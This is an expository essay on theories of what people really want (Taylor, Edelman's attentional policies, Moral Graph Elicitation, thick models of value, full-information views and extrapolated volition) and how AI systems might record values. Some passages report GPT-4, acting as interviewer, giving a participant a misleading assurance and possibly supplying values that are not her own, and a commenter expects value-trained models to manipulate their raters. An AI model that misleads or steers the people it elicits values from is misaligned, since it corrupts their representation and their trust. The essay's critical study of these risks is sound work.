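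A designer could avoid the weights by ranking desires instead. The system would sort Ana's desires into higher and lower kinds, satisfy the higher ones first, and use the lower ones only to break ties. If learning Portuguese is a higher desire and watching clips a lower one, the system picks the course whether the strength of her desire to learn is 5 or 1.

Taylor thinks that higher goods are *incommensurable* with ordinary desires, meaning that the two have no common unit, so no quantity of ice cream could make it right to stay on the towel instead of saving the drowning child. A weighted sum can't capture this. Suppose the desire to save the child has strength 5 and weight 100, for a total of 500, while each small pleasure on the beach has strength 8 and weight 1. One ice cream would not outweigh saving the child, but 63 such pleasures would, because they add up to 504. A larger weight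 would only raise the number of pleasures needed.

Adding up desires also means treating every conflict like the one between lunch and the swim. The hungry man regrets having to wait, because he would have liked to satisfy both desires. Someone who resists making a spiteful remark doesn't regret losing the chance to hurt his friend, and wouldn't want a way to be both spiteful and kind. A designer could make the formula give the right answer by setting the weight of spite to zero, but the judgement that spite deserves no weight would have come from outside the formula. For the desires that remain, values-weighting treats Ana as a simple weigher with adjusted numbers.

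Defenders of the sum can fairly point out that people do trade higher goods against lower ones. A devoted father will miss a school concert because he is tired, and few people would say he has stopped valuing his daughter. A strict ranking handles this badly. A system that followed one would never show Ana a clip as long as she had any wish to study. It would put five more minutes of verbs at midnight ahead of an hour of laughing after a terrible day, though she might reasonably think the laughter mattered more that night.

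Ranking desires also doesn't settle conflicts between two higher ones. Taylor uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either join the French Resistance or stay with his ailing mother to argue that choosing doesn't create the value of either course. If it did, the young man could escape his dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer mattered. A system that put both patriotism and love for one's mother in the higher class wouldn't help him choose, and adding more classes would help only if somebody knew which of the two ranked higher.

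A combination of the two rules fits Taylor better than either does alone. When Ana is choosing between a kitchen clip and a dog clip, nothing important is at stake, and the system can go by the strength of her desires. When she has said that something matters to her in a different way, the system can reserve time for it, such as three study evenings a week, and choose clips by the strength of her desires the rest of the time. Somebody still has to decide how many evenings to reserve, so a number is still missing. But Ana can understand and dispute "three evenings a week" more easily than a weight of 1.6.

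### Do people really evaluate themselves this way?

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan objects that Taylor makes people out to be more reflective and more moral than they are. Meijer quotes his observations, from *Self Expressions* (1996), that normal people scratch where it itches and that even those who make ethical evaluations often plan their holidays on other grounds. Flanagan thinks it would be "excessively moralistic" to want them to do otherwise. He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between weak and strong evaluators, since nobody is purely one or the other.

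Taylor's defenders have good replies to much of this. As Meijer recounts, Ruth Abbey points out that Taylor never said every choice involves strong evaluation, and Nicholas Smith points out that strong values needn't be moral. Taylor mentions aesthetic ones, so a pianist who refuses to play a tasteless arrangement could be evaluating strongly without thinking the arrangement is immoral. Meijer adds that the simple weigher is an imaginary figure Taylor used to show what human life would be like without strong evaluation. The distinction is then between kinds of judgement, and the same person can make both.

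Reflection is a harder issue. In *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), Laitinen defends Taylor against Flanagan and explains that people can be strong evaluators even if they hold a theory that denies it. Their evaluations may show mainly in which losses would throw them into crisis. This makes Taylor's claim much more plausible but also makes strong evaluations harder for a system to find. Consider a man who visits his wife in a care home every afternoon and says only that he likes to get out of the house. The visits may matter to him more than anything else in his life. An assistant that searched his messages for words like "meaningful" could easily rank them below a hobby he describes at length.

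Flanagan's other example is a woman convinced that her style, fashion or social class is superior. He says she is a strong evaluator too if strong evaluation only requires ranking things as better and worse. Meijer partly accepts this but insists that Taylor doesn't mean that any ranking counts, because strong evaluation concerns goals worth pursuing in themselves. That reply works only if some goals really are worth more than others, whatever the woman thinks.

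### Does worth depend on the person's attitudes?

By *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor was saying openly that strong evaluations use standards whose validity doesn't depend on our own desires and choices, and that we can judge those desires by these standards. In a 2011 paper, he says that strong evaluations "track some reality". Barry traces this side of his thought to Elizabeth Anscombe, another of Taylor's mentors, who held that some actions, such as murder, are wrong whatever their consequences.

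Paul Johnston, in *The Contradictions of Modern Moral Philosophy* (1999), denies that people need such standards to evaluate their desires. In his example, as Meijer describes it, someone who wants to be famous can judge her other desires by whether they help or hinder that goal, even though the goal depends entirely on her own preferences. In the same way, Ana can use her wish to talk to people in Lisbon as a standard for judging how she spends her evenings, without supposing that Portuguese has value independent of what she wants.

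In reply, Taylor asks what people would be willing to lose. Someone who prefers vanilla may not mind if the preference fades, but hardly anyone who cares about people being tortured would want to stop caring. This shows that people don't regard all their preferences as equal, but not that they are right about an independent fact, because Johnston could say that they care about torture victims and also care about continuing to care. Meijer complains that Johnston simply assumes that values are subjective. Meijer may be right, but also admits that Taylor's account of what lies behind our evaluations is undeveloped and tentative.

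The disagreement makes no practical difference to many of Ana's decisions. Both sides can agree that she is mistaken if the clips keep her from something she cares about more, or if she is taking the course for reasons she would reject once she noticed them. A system could rely on those judgements without settling the nature of value.

Tomás's father taught him that it is shameful for a man to dance, and Tomás judges his desire to dance to be low, not merely inconvenient. This is a strong evaluation, so a system that weighted desires by their significance to him would block the dance videos even more confidently than one that followed Frankfurt. In the 1979 essay, Taylor counts a person as unfree if he is paralysed by the fear of breaking a norm that he has internalised but that doesn't authentically reflect him, though Tomás thinks that his father's norm does reflect him.

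In his theory of positive liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Taylor's, John Christman judges how a person came to his view, not the norm itself. The person must have known of genuine alternatives and weighed them rationally, without others manipulating him. If Tomás has met men who dance, thought about it calmly and still agrees with his father, Christman would have to accept his answer. Taylor could say that Tomás is wrong, because dancing isn't shameful and is a good part of a life. Most readers will agree, but a designer who built that judgement into an app would be relying on a view about dancing that didn't come from Tomás.

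## AI proposals that record values instead of preferences

Taylor offers no procedure for finding out what matters to a person, and a system can't weigh Ana's desires by their significance without one. Joe Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, proposed an interview as one such procedure. He and two colleagues later had a chatbot interview 500 Americans this way about how an AI should answer difficult questions.

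Edelman admits that revealed preferences are hard to replace, because they are detailed, cover every part of life, and leave a record even for people who are bad at explaining themselves. He wanted a record of values that would keep as many of these advantages as possible.

### Values as policies of attention

A revealed preference shows which of the available options someone picked. Edelman points out that by then the person has already made a bigger choice about what to look for. When he makes a witty remark to colleagues, he picks it over staying silent, but he had earlier taken up the habit of looking for witty things to say. He thinks the habit reveals more about him than the remark does. He calls this kind of habit an *attentional policy*, a regular practice of attending to certain things when making a certain kind of choice. Two shoppers with different attentional policies may buy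 the same kettle, one looking for a low price and the other for something that will last.

These policies are more specific than the usual names for values. Two people who both say they value honesty may attend to different things. One notices how she feels about each topic and lets it show, while the other watches for false impressions his words might give and corrects them. The policies also compete, because nobody can attend to everything at once. Someone looking for a clever reply may not notice that a colleague is upset.

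Edelman counts an attentional policy as a value only if it is *constitutive*, meaning that the person thinks attending to these things is part of living well or of doing something well. Drivers watch the road because they don't want to crash, and he calls a policy like this *instrumental*. His example of a constitutive policy is being open with friends. Opening up brought him benefits, such as unexpected help from a friend, but he took them as signs that honesty belongs in a good friendship. Like Taylor's strong evaluation, this distinction sets aside whatever a person chooses only because it is useful.

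The interviewer checks whether a person really has a policy by asking which options she has noticed recently. If she tries to be vulnerable with others, she should be able to list some opportunities to do so, including ones she let pass. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, isn't vulnerable when he gives directions to a stranger. This is a good test because it relies on memories, and someone repeating a slogan won't have many.

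The interviewer then asks why the policy is wise. If the policy is instrumental, the person will probably give a few reasons that all concern one result, such as keeping her job. If it is constitutive, her reasons will be more varied, and she may feel she has only begun to discover them. The interviewer also asks her to suppose the reasons no longer held. Someone who speaks carefully at work only because his boss fires people for imprecision would be glad to stop if the boss didn't care.

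Edelman then asks whether she would be better off if she could clone herself and leave the task to the clone. Most people would let a clone watch the road, but few would send one to confide in a friend. He also asks where her attention goes during the activity, because someone who wants a result keeps checking whether she is getting it.

The clone question is useful for Ana because an assistant that does her Portuguese exercises is much like a clone. She will happily let it do them all if she only wants the certificate, but will keep at least some for herself if she wants to speak the language. Yet if she could wake up fluent tomorrow, she would probably accept, because she looks forward to talking to people in Lisbon. Studying is then a means to that, and the value to record is something like looking for chances to talk with people in their own language. An app that served this value might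 offer her a conversation partner instead of a verb lesson, which would be better than either option in her feed.

The clips are harder to classify. Ana wouldn't send a clone to watch them for her, and while she watches she isn't checking whether she has achieved anything. By those two tests her scrolling seems constitutive, but at breakfast she would deny that it is part of living well. Edelman reports that his conditions almost always coincide, but he gives no figures, and the appendix meant for an interview transcript contains only the words "to be done". Compulsive habits seem likely to be an exception, and a recommender needs to classify them correctly. To classify Ana's scrolling, an interviewer would have to rely mainly on her reasons.

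### Counting only meaningful choices

Edelman calls a choice *meaningful* if constitutive policies led the person to the option she chose. He suggests that recommenders, and economists who measure welfare, should count only meaningful choices. In his example, Janet explains that she took a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because her children won't eat otherwise and she believes in taking responsibility for her family.

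The interviewer checks whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for Janet and then goes through the options she considered. If taking responsibility guided her search, she will have looked at many ways of doing so, and the job expresses her values. If she was looking for any job that would feed her children, her list will be narrower. The choice then reflects her situation more than her values, and Edelman thinks she really prefers a situation in which she could choose by her values.

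Edelman's rule would stop companies from getting credit for making their products unavoidable. He mentions cars that people need to get to work and social media accounts they need to find a job. Engagement figures count every login in a product's favor, but his rule would leave out logins by people who had no real alternative.

In effect, this is values-weighting with only two weights, 0 and 1. Suppose Ana's app records 27 evenings of watching clips and 3 of studying verbs in a month. An interviewer finds that all three study evenings expressed a value, and so did two of the clip evenings, when Ana was looking for something to make her sister laugh. Verbs come out ahead by three to two, without anyone having to choose a weight of 1.6. But the result now depends on how the interviewer sorts the evenings. If two more clip evenings are judged meaningful, clips come out ahead by four to three.

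A weight of 0 is also unfair to Janet. Suppose she has two dreary offers and takes the one that covers the rent. Because she chose out of desperation, the choice counts for nothing, though few of her other choices will affect her life as much. Edelman would at least ask Janet whether she wished her options had been different, but he admits he isn't sure how to include her answer in the calculation. It would be better to count a forced choice as evidence of which available option is least bad, but not as evidence that she is content.

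### From interviews to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used the language model GPT-4 to interview people about their values. They wanted to decide how a chatbot should treat everyone, so their method, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, combines people's values as well as recording them. OpenAI, which made GPT-4, supported the work.

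They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a certain kind of choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the check for quiet reflects a value, because it concerns something she cherishes about friendship.

Each participant chose one of three messages a user might send a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant told the interviewer what the chatbot should consider when replying. If participants answered with a rule or slogan, the interviewer could ask what good thing the rule protected,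 when they had lived by it themselves, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.

GPT-4 then summed up the conversation in a *values card*, which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. Under "Igniting Curiosity", a card from the parenting question, the chatbot should look for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide people towards their passions. If the new card closely matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card and asked how well it represented her.

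To compare two cards, the researchers asked which was wiser in a particular context. They define one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may show more clearly what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. They take from Taylor the idea that people can recognise a change as an improvement without an ultimate standard for measuring both views.

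GPT-4 wrote short stories about such changes. In one, a person who wants to instil discipline realises that the point was to foster a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. Participants each read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*. Some pairs have no arrow. For example, participants didn't think igniting curiosity was better or worse than fostering a healthy family environment, because someone who moved from one to the other would just care about something different.

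The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, in which each card passes part of its score along its arrows. Suppose that participants judge curiosity wiser than three other values and judge patience wiser than curiosity. In the usual version of PageRank, with each card starting at 1 and passing on 85 percent of its score, the results are:

Curiosity = 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3.55

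Patience = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02

Patience wins even though only one arrow points to it and three point to curiosity. The paper compares this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. A value that few people would have thought of can win if others recognise it as an improvement. But one doubtful arrow near the top can change the winner.

### What the participants thought

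The 500 participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and the interviews produced a card for 97 percent of them. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which each value was supposedly wiser than the one before.

Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, adds that 71 percent said it had clarified their thinking. People whose opening messages were highly ideological were just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on pol.is, a website where participants submit statements and vote on them. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than both on every relevant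 survey question.

This is good evidence that people recognise themselves in the cards and like being interviewed, which is hard to achieve when the subject is abortion. It is weaker evidence for attentional policies. The people on pol.is had no attentive interviewer, so the interview alone may explain the difference. A fairer comparison would have a chatbot interview people for the same 15 minutes and write up their ordinary opinions.

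It is also unclear how choosy participants were. When they picked cards that would be wise to apply to their own question, they chose 38.2 percent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 percent of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but many of the cards may just be agreeable enough to suit almost any conversation. Participants did turn down most of the cards they saw. A more revealing test would be to show people a card that contradicted their own interview and see how many accepted it.

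The paper explains another figure of 89 percent in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who thought their value had a fair position in the graph, between one that others judged less wise and one that others judged wiser. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. These are very different findings, because someone can think their value's position is fair without preferring the winning value.

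Each arrow also depends on fewer people than the sample size suggests. If 500 participants read three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements, an average of at most 15 per arrow. That is enough for a trial, but too few to show that Americans in general would agree with any particular arrow.

The paper's most interesting claim is that its method can find expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22 percent). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

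Participants also judged cards and arrows rather than a chatbot's answers. Nobody had yet trained a model on the graph, and according to the paper, full legitimacy would depend on what people thought of such a model's behaviour. The researchers were already training one on a larger graph, and Klingefjord raised $5,550 through *Wise AI* towards fine-tuning an open model. At the end of 2025, Edelman and a larger group still listed as an open question whether values recorded this way could reliably guide an AI in ways that users would endorse.

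### Thick models of value

That group's paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), makes the method part of a wider programme. The concern is that information about users changes as it moves through a company. A person wants meaningful connection, the recommender records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, structured descriptions of what people care about and why. These models limit what can count as a value but leave open which values people should have, much as grammar rules out some strings of words but leaves open what people say.

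The paper criticises preference-based models on three grounds. These models mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, so they record the same preference for a person who puts her career before her relationships whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They rank options but leave out people's reasons, which makes a dispute about free speech look like a difference in taste. They also treat social practices as private benefits, although people who applaud a performance are following a shared way of showing appreciation.

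Researchers have tried to repair these models by leaving out choices people make while addicted, or by adding preferences about preferences. The paper argues that somebody still has to decide which conditions distort a choice, and that a ranking of options can't settle this. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Edelman's method, because somebody had to decide that only constitutive policies count.

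The paper also criticises developers who write values as plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't determine which. People can also put political slogans in such text. A system may suggest a value to a user and then treat her agreement as proof that she holds it.

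A thick model should meet three requirements:

- It should separate values from fads, addictions and outside pressure.
- It should represent shared values and norms as well as individual ones.
- It should keep enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations.

Moral Graph Elicitation is the paper's main worked example, but its values cards are also text. GPT-4 writes them, and in the 2024 demonstration it also chose the card for each stage of a conversation. When Ana pastes in her exercises, the instruction "look for moments when she can work out the next sentence herself" is more definite than "be helpful", but the system still has to work out that she wants to learn.

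A commenter on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection. The commenter credits the good results to the language model's common sense and thinks the format of the values mainly determines how much of the reasoning people can read. The commenter expects that training a model hard to score well on particular values would bring back the usual problems, such as an incentive to manipulate the people giving the scores. That seems right, but a readable format is still useful because Ana could cross out a line on a card, which she can't do with a reward model.

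Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist. They are therefore comparing the known faults of working systems with the hoped-for benefits of an approach that hardly anyone has used.

Their complaint that the field relies too much on preferences has some support. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and only 3 percent gave a "thick" account, by which the reviewers meant one that placed values in their social context. The 3 percent figure is rough because pairs of reviewers agreed only 53 percent of the time on whether an account was thick or thin. The review doesn't show that a thick account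 would work better.

### Finding a value or supplying one

Edelman concedes that his method requires people to be more introspective and articulate than revealed preference does, and that its results are harder to verify. A system that relied on it might work best for people who are good at talking about themselves. The 97 percent completion rate doesn't remove this worry, because a chatbot can write a fluent card that misstates a person's values.

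His questions may still help quiet people more than asking them directly about their values would. The man who visits his wife in a care home might shrug if asked what is meaningful to him, but if asked what he looks out for when he arrives, he might say he checks whether she has eaten and whether anyone has opened the curtains. A good interviewer could make an accurate card from that answer.

Edelman also hopes to infer values from other data, such as a shopper's purchases. *AI and My Values* (2026) tried something similar with casual conversations, although it used a standard psychological list of 19 values instead of attentional policies. A language model charted each participant's values from their chats, and participants compared this chart with one based on their own questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which. Three quarters preferred the questionnaire's chart. The model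 did badly on values that never came up in the chats, but it could help where the questions had confused people. One participant realised she had misread the items about leadership after seeing that the model had got them right. These results suggest that, for now, chats are better used to check people's own accounts of their values than to replace them.

The more serious danger is that the interviewer, GPT-4, supplies the value. Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full, with a woman who begins by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 eventually offers her a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepts it for Christians but objects that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. GPT-4 says the card won't guide conversations with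 all users, but she still says no. When it asks about her own conversations only, she answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanks her for submitting her value and doesn't offer a new card.

She had clearly rejected part of the card, and the interviewer's assurance was misleading. The question was how a chatbot should reply to other people, and the institute's stated aim was a single model to suit both Republicans and Democrats. Nothing on the card limits it to Christians. One interview doesn't show how often this happened, but a survey asking people whether they feel represented might miss it, since she might have said yes.

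The stories about becoming wiser carry a similar risk, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, and suggest using real stories from users' conversations instead. They also argue that false values are hard to plant, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what attending to it is like. This argument is stronger when an interviewer asks about recent choices than when it offers a finished card. The researchers could test for bias by writing an equally persuasive story in which the character changes in the opposite direction. If most readers again thought the character had become wiser, the researchers should drop the arrow.

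### What the definition leaves out

The woman in the interview also said that the unborn child has a soul and feels pain. Neither claim appears on her card, because a card records what a person attends to when choosing, not what she believes. Klingefjord and colleagues would answer that many conflicts are illusory, since people adopt slogans to serve values that others could share. For instance, someone may oppose hierarchies because she wants to hear from people with less power. In about 4 percent of cases, they could not find a value that both sides thought wiser, so they left the conflict out of the graph.

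This answer works well for some slogans, but not for the woman's main point. Two people may agree that the girl should consult her conscience and talk to someone with more experience, and still disagree about whether an abortion would kill a child. A chatbot that follows the winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", will treat the decision as a matter for the girl's own conscience. That may be the right way to behave, but the method reaches this agreement partly by leaving out the belief people disagree about.

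The definition also has trouble with outcomes. A father whose daughter is seriously ill would gladly let a clone, or a better doctor, look for a treatment, so his search is instrumental. Her recovery isn't an attentional policy either. Edelman could say that the father's care for her shows in other things he does, such as noticing when she is frightened and sitting with her. But he would give up every hour of sitting with her if it made her well. An assistant working for him needs to know this goal as well as his values, and it could record both.

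The exclusions help more with Tomás and his blocked dance videos. Edelman says in a footnote that a policy is instrumental if someone follows it only to conform to a vision of how people should be. If Tomás avoids dancing only to live up to his father's idea of a man, the system wouldn't count this as one of his values. Neither Frankfurt's rule nor a weight based on significance gave that result. But if Tomás believes that restraint is part of being a good man, has many reasons for it and refuses to leave it to a clone, he would pass the tests, and "restraint" would go on a card. A moral graph might still rank a card about the joy of dancing above it, if most strangers who read a story about a man like him decided that he had become wiser.

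## The view that real wants are what a person would want under better conditions

A designer could ask what Tomás himself would want if he knew more and thought more clearly, instead of letting strangers decide whether he has become wiser. Suppose he blocks dance videos partly because he believes his friends would despise a man who dances. If they wouldn't, and learning this would end his wish for the block, on this view the block isn't what he really wants. The standard still comes from Tomás, as in Frankfurt's theory, but he can be wrong about what he wants, as Taylor insists.

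### Full-information theories

Philosophers developed this idea mainly to explain what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her. According to *full-information theories*, what is good for her therefore depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Some economists similarly try to correct for mistakes in consumers' choices.

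The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, at times when they could affect the desire being tested, and nobody tries to talk her into anything. If the desire would fade under this treatment, Brandt counts it as irrational. Ana would picture her tired mornings each time she reached for the app, and if her craving wore off, it would fail the test. But a craving might also survive just because it was stubborn, so the test is easier on deep habits than on brief whims.

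Peter Railton, another American philosopher, looks at what an improved version of a person would want for the actual one. Applied to Ana, his definition is roughly this:

Something is good for Ana if and only if a fully informed and rational version of her, thinking about the actual Ana's situation, would want the actual Ana to want it.

The definition is worded in a roundabout way because a fully informed Ana would already know her Portuguese verbs and not need a lesson, but she could still want the actual Ana to take one. However, the definition concerns Ana's good, and people can really want things that are bad for them. Ana might choose to nurse a difficult aunt, for example, even if she were fully informed and it made her own life much worse.

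### Extrapolating one person's will

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. His proposal combines the wills of all humanity, but it starts from an account of one person's will. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*.

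He gives several reasons for thinking that handing over box A wouldn't help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, he would later wish he had chosen differently, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all favor giving Fred box B, but they don't all apply to Ana. She isn't disappointed while the clip is playing, she does regret it at breakfast, and she may have no mistaken beliefs about it.

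A comment on the forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, outlines how an AI could make the correction. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. An accurate model of his decisions will predict that he drinks it. The AI separates what he values from what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that he won't drink it. The comment includes the caveat that a real person's decisions are too messy for anyone to extract consistent values this easily. In Ana's case, the AI would have to decide whether "one more clip will relax me" is a belief it can correct or just the way her craving feels.

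Yudkowsky's better conditions include more than accurate beliefs. He wants to know what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The idea of thinking faster is fairly simple. For example, someone may plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks when another week's thought would have shown him an easier way.

Being more the person one wishes to be differs from the other conditions because it adds neither facts nor time. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but rationalises the decision as protecting other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

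Fred's hope is a second-order desire, and the theory needs a reason to side with it. Readers will readily do so because the alternative is murder, but Tomás also hopes to become someone else, a man who doesn't love dancing. His case is harder because the AI is also supposed to ask whether a person wants a given desire included in his volition at all. If it asked Tomás as he is now, it would discard his love of dancing before he had learned anything. Asking a better-informed Tomás would require somebody to specify how much better informed he should be.

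A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the person as having perfect self-knowledge and "better self-control or self-modification ability". Self-knowledge might help Tomás, but he would use better self-control to stop watching people dance.

### Which facts, how much reflection, what mood?

A designer who applies the test to Ana first has to choose which facts to give her. If she hears that an hour of clips a night adds up to 365 hours a year, she might want to study instead. But if she also learns that she remembers very little of what she studies after nine, she might keep the clips and move the course to Saturday mornings. Full information would include both facts, along with what every clip and every conversation in Lisbon would be like.

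The designer also has to decide how long Ana reflects. After ten minutes she might want to keep her limit. After a week she might conclude that watching the clips is a symptom of working too late, and after a year that she should leave her job. Any of these could be good advice, but an app can use only the first to decide what to show her tonight.

Ana's mood also matters, since she might choose the lesson when calm and the clip when exhausted. Treating the calm choice as what she really wants works less well for a terrible day, because by breakfast she may have forgotten how badly she needed to laugh.

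### Comparing lives from the inside

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that to compare two lives fairly, the informed person would have to know what each is like to live. Ana can't learn what having Portuguese friends would be like by reading a description of life in Lisbon. But if she lived both lives in turn, the first would affect how she experienced the second. Making her forget the first would remove that effect, but she would need the memory back to compare them.

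The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could hold all these experiences together and still have a point of view. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains this by comparing two choices. Picking licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but deciding whether to become sensitive to other people or stay stubbornly oblivious to them means choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate either life fully, a person has to be a certain kind of person already. An advisor who could become both kinds would be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

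Another comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently also by Yudkowsky, suggests avoiding this problem by having the AI judge possible lives by the person's current values, without living them on her behalf. The commenter says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him any. He is right about heroin, but Ana's current values may themselves need improving. If she has never had a close friend from another country, she may undervalue such a friendship, and she would have to live through one to find out.

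Norlin points out that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, only very hard to imagine. Rosati's objection also applies only to full information. She writes about "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Ana can reach those conditions on a quiet Sunday, and she doesn't need to compare every life open to her to decide about an hour on Tuesday. This defends the everyday version of the test, but only by dropping the claim that one final, fully informed answer defines what she really wants.

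### Why listen to an idealised self?

Rosati's other objection is that even if an ideal advisor could exist, the actual person may have no reason to care what it wants. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor would need empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and would then probably want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, the advice appeals to feelings she doesn't share. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like it.

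The comparison is a little unfair, since the blunt woman may lose her friends, which she could care about without any empathy. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies more generally that a person's ideals count among her motives, even when they conflict with her other desires. If the woman would like to be kinder, an empathetic advisor speaks for something she already cares about. This reply works well for people who have such an ideal, but it again relies on a desire about what kind of person to be. Tomás's ideal came from his father, and an advisor who shared it would tell him to keep the block.

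Sobel adds that an idealised self used to a nearly perfect life might conclude that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. The same commenter attributes this to the way people judge gains and losses relative to their current position, typically weighing losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as gains. If the advisor rates its own life at 100 and Ana's at 40, becoming Ana would be a loss of 60, which would feel at least as bad as a gain of 120 would feel good. But the advisor should be rating Ana's life, not what it would lose by becoming her. An evening that raises her from 40 to 41 is a gain for her, even if the advisor would find it dull.

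That answers Sobel's worry about death but not Rosati's worry about authority. The advisor might correctly value everything Ana now enjoys and still want something for her that she can't understand.

### The order of reflection

Two idealised versions of Ana might also disagree because they read the same things in a different order. Suppose she reads a memoir by a woman who moved abroad at forty and learned the language, and then an essay arguing that self-improvement is a way of never being satisfied. The memoir may inspire her, and she may then find the essay cynical. If she reads the essay first, the memoir may strike her as self-deception. Both versions of Ana have read the same pages but trust different ones, and more facts won't necessarily make them agree.

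Trott's forum post *Alignment* proposed that an AI should do what its creator would have wanted after careful thought. One commenter recognised this as Yudkowsky's idea applied to a single person. Another collected objections to it, including an old one from a user called Marcello that a person's mood when she hears an argument could influence whether she comes to trust it. Yudkowsky's own requirements increase the number of conclusions a person could reach. He doesn't want to extrapolate someone who makes her decisions alone in a padded cell, so the AI must also predict whom Ana talks to, and her sister and her boss may lead her to different conclusions.

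Yudkowsky did allow for disagreement of this kind. He calls it *spread* when a person's extrapolated will is unpredictable, such as a 30 percent chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. He calls it *muddle* when her will contradicts itself, so that she would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. If there is too much of either, his AI is supposed to stop and consult a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. That is a sensible precaution, but if most of Ana's important choices have a wide spread, the AI will offer little guidance on them.

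A commenter on Trott's post guesses that the problem is smaller when reflection is limited. If someone were twice as clever and thought for ten times as long, with ten times as much information, their wants might change in a fairly consistent direction, even if unlimited reflection had no single end point. The guess is plausible for some questions. Most versions of Ana will probably agree that she should sleep more. There is less reason to expect them to agree about whether she should move to Lisbon, because a small difference early on can change whom she meets and what she comes to love.

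### Who chooses the conditions?

If what a person would want depends on the conditions, somebody has to choose those conditions. Franklin and colleagues argue that the usual requirements, such as full information, rational reflection and freedom from pressure, are themselves preferences about preferences. Someone may feel that her true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of her life, and Franklin and colleagues cite a study that found emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Ana may learn more about how much Portugal matters to her from crying at Lisbon airport than from a calm breakfast at home.

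A designer could let Ana choose the conditions, but she might choose badly. Leaving the choice to an idealised Ana doesn't help, because the designer needs to know the conditions before he can say what the idealised Ana is like. He also can't just check whether Ana would approve of the process afterwards, because people can approve of a bad process, as those who join a cult on a weekend retreat usually do.

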